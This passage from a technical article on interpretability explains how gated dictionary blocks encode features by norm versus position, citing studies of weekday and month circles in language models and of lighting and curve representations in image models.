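| 0° | 1 | 3 | 2.24 |
| 60° | 1 | 2.65 | 2.24 |
| 120° | 1 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |

Suppose the gate requires a norm of 1.5. (A gate that keeps the k largest blocks has no fixed threshold, but the norm of the weakest block it keeps acts as one for each input.) With the shift in the plane, the block stays off when cos θ is below −0.69, even though the feature is present. This happens when θ is more than 133 degrees from zero in either direction, or about 26% of the circle.

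The principal components don't reveal the gap, because they are computed only from inputs on which the block fires. The average of those inputs lies at 2.31 instead of 2, so the estimated centre is also wrong. As written, Fel and colleagues' formula does not subtract this average, so the first component would point mainly towards the centre of the circle rather than along a direction in which the feature varies.

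Looking only at the strongest examples makes this problem worse. Of 1,000 positions spaced evenly round the circle, the six with the largest norms lie within about 1 degree of θ = 0. These six would look very similar, so a reviewer could conclude that the block represents a single value of the feature. A high score in Chang and Krutsylo's six-image review could therefore reflect only one side of a block. Choosing examples from the whole range of coordinates would avoid this.

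### Weekdays and months in language models

Language models contain such circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the directions of ordinary SAEs by similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week or the months formed a circle in calendar order. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured a kind of intensity, which also set the circle's radius, so they describe the shape as closer to a cone. On an ideal cone, the norm measures intensity and the angle gives the day or month.

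Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the position. The prompts were 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 of them correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. For each prompt, they moved the activation at the day's name to the place of another day on a fitted circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. They calculated the new point from the circle alone, so the position was enough to specify the day.

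At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted for the purpose. The output score of the original answer minus that of the new one averaged −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted plane, where lower values mean a stronger effect. At layer 6, the same SAE plane reached −2.32, while the same fitted plane had no effect.

Steering from one day to another also works better along the curve than straight across it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a closed curve through the average activations for each answer in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved an activation along the curve, the model's most probable answer passed through the days in order. On a straight path, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle,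 unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. One likely reason is that a straight path changes the activation's length as well as its angle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday on the centred circle, its norm is 0.22 of the radius.

In real text, the centre of the circle shifts with the context. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took 32,799 web excerpts that ended in a weekday and projected the final activations onto the weekday plane. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 radii, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. When they replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23. The preceding text therefore mostly moves the whole circle without turning it. With an offset of 0.6 radii, the norm of a day could be from 0.4 to 1.6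 radii, depending on the day and the context. A gate receives only one version of each text, so it cannot subtract that average.

The length can also carry information besides how strongly a feature is present. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that leave the day uncertain between two options, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activation at the end of the sentence moved inwards along the direction of one day, not round the circle towards the other. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than for a sentence that left no doubt about the day. The shorter length here means uncertainty about the day, but a reading based on length alone would treat it as a weaker presence of weekdays.

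### Curves, lighting and generated images

The norm can track a physical quantity in image models too. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a simulated sun, varying its direction and height. They searched the DINOv3 dictionary for blocks whose contributions varied with the lighting, and two stood out. One tracked the amount of cast shadow, and the norm of the other followed the scene's luminance at every height of the sun. If a patch is dark enough, such a block may no longer be among the active blocks, and "dim" becomes indistinguishable from "absent". Some agreement is expected because they chose the blocks for their response to these same renderings. The stronger evidence is that both blocks responded to lighting on all twelve objects.

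A block in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, represents the orientation of curves. Earlier work had found neurons in this network that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that stayed active as they turned a synthetic curve through 360 degrees. The block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they split into harmonics. The first harmonic goes round once per turn of the curve and accounts for 59% of the variance. The second and third go round two and three times and account for 18% and 12%. All three were well above a random baseline, which is a needed check because any closed loop can be split into harmonics.

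If each harmonic traced a perfect circle, the block's norm would be the same for every orientation, and only the coordinates would show which way the curve faces. The weaker harmonics matter more than their variance suggests. A small turn moves the projection onto harmonic k by an amount proportional to k, so the squared distance between neighbouring orientations is proportional to

0.59 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 + 0.12 × 9 = 2.39

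compared with 0.89 if the first harmonic held all this variance. Neighbouring orientations are therefore about 1.6 times further apart than on a plain circle of the same energy. Whether the later layers of InceptionV1 make use of this extra separation is a separate question, which the decomposition can't answer.

Steering gives more direct evidence that positions matter. In SDXL, a model that generates images from text, Fel and colleagues found a 16-dimensional block for pretzels. They prompted the model for a pretzel while holding the block's contribution at a value it had taken on another input. Different values gave visibly different images. For blocks that represent hats, men and coffee, they fitted Kohonen's older self-organizing map to the contributions and used its grid points as targets. Neighbouring grid points tended to give similar images. These results are only pictures, with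 no measured effect size. The grid points can also differ in length as well as direction, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from position alone.

### When the norm is enough

The norm is enough to explain a block's effect on the output if the later layers respond in the same way to every position with that norm. On a centred circle, this requires a nonlinear step, because a weighted sum of the coordinates varies with position unless it is always zero, just as a linear filter's response varies when an edge shifts. An energy unit could respond to "weekday" regardless of the day. On a cone, a linear step can be enough, because a weighted sum along the axis gives the intensity at every angle.

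One can test this by rotating a block's contribution at a fixed norm, then scaling it at a fixed angle, and comparing the effects on the output:

1. Run the network on an input that activates the block, and record the output.
2. Turn the block's coordinates to another position that the block takes on real inputs, keeping the norm the same. Add the difference between the new and old contributions to the activation, so that everything else in it stays unchanged.
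3. Return to the original coordinates and multiply them by a factor that moves the activation equally far.
4. As a control, move the activation equally far in a random direction outside the block.

Turning a contribution of norm r by an angle θ moves it by 2r sin(θ/2). A turn of one weekday moves it by 0.87r, and scaling it by 0.13 or 1.87 moves it the same distance. If, over many inputs, rotation has no more effect than the control and scaling has a large effect, the norm is enough for that output. If rotation has a large effect, reading only the norm misses something the network uses. If neither has much effect, the output hardly depends on the block in these contexts.

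This test is a proposal, not an established procedure for gated blocks. The closest experiments used circles fitted to weekdays. Engels and colleagues set the activation in layer 5 of Mistral 7B to points on a grid of 100 angles and 21 radii, with the radii ranging from 0 to twice the circle's radius. They recorded which day the model ranked highest at each point and concluded that the angle encodes the day. They did not compare the sizes of the changes caused by rotation and scaling.

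Gupta and colleagues used a similar grid and measured how strongly a late layer reacts to very small movements round the circle and along its radius. When they changed an activation in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, movement round the circle had 3.7 times as much effect midway between two days as it did at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. These ratios compare places on the circle, not the two kinds of movement, but they mean that a rotation of a few degrees away from Monday may change very little, even though a rotation all the way to Tuesday changes the day. The test should therefore use rotations as large as the gaps between real positions.

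Rotating an activation about zero can move it off a circle that isn't centred there. If the circle has radius 1 and centre (2, 0), rotating its furthest point by 90 degrees takes it from (3, 0) to (0, 3), which is 2.6 away from the nearest point on the circle. The network may react to such an unnatural activation for reasons unrelated to the feature. Rotating about the circle's own centre avoids this but changes the norm, except between mirror-image positions, so the effects of length and position can't be fully separated.

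The test can also miss an effect if a feature is split across blocks, because rotating one block leaves the rest of the feature in place. Jerpelea and Ananthram report that they had to remove several blocks together to see the effect of features on labelled ImageNet pictures.

### Structure that the network may not use

Coordinates can mislead in the opposite way, by showing a neat pattern that plays no part in the computation. GPT-2 arranges both weekdays and months in circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, which is about chance. Its weekday circle may serve some other purpose, but it doesn't let the model count days.

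A model that answers well may calculate by some method other than turning the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out what month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converting 14 to February. When they transferred the relevant part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The transferred activation also distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21. Both are September on a circle of twelve months, so a calculation that only turned this circle would have lost the difference.

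Circles do appear at this stage of the calculation, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by setting the angles on these circles, but they also made the radii ten times larger, so the result does not isolate the effect of rotation. The finding is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the point where the model reads the name of the day. A model can use a position on a circle to identify the starting day and then count forward by other means.

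Engels and colleagues found that, on the circle of weekdays, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

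They then gave the model sentences that break off just before a time of day, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance off the circle, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the predicted time by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane and makes practically no use of the small shifts inside it.
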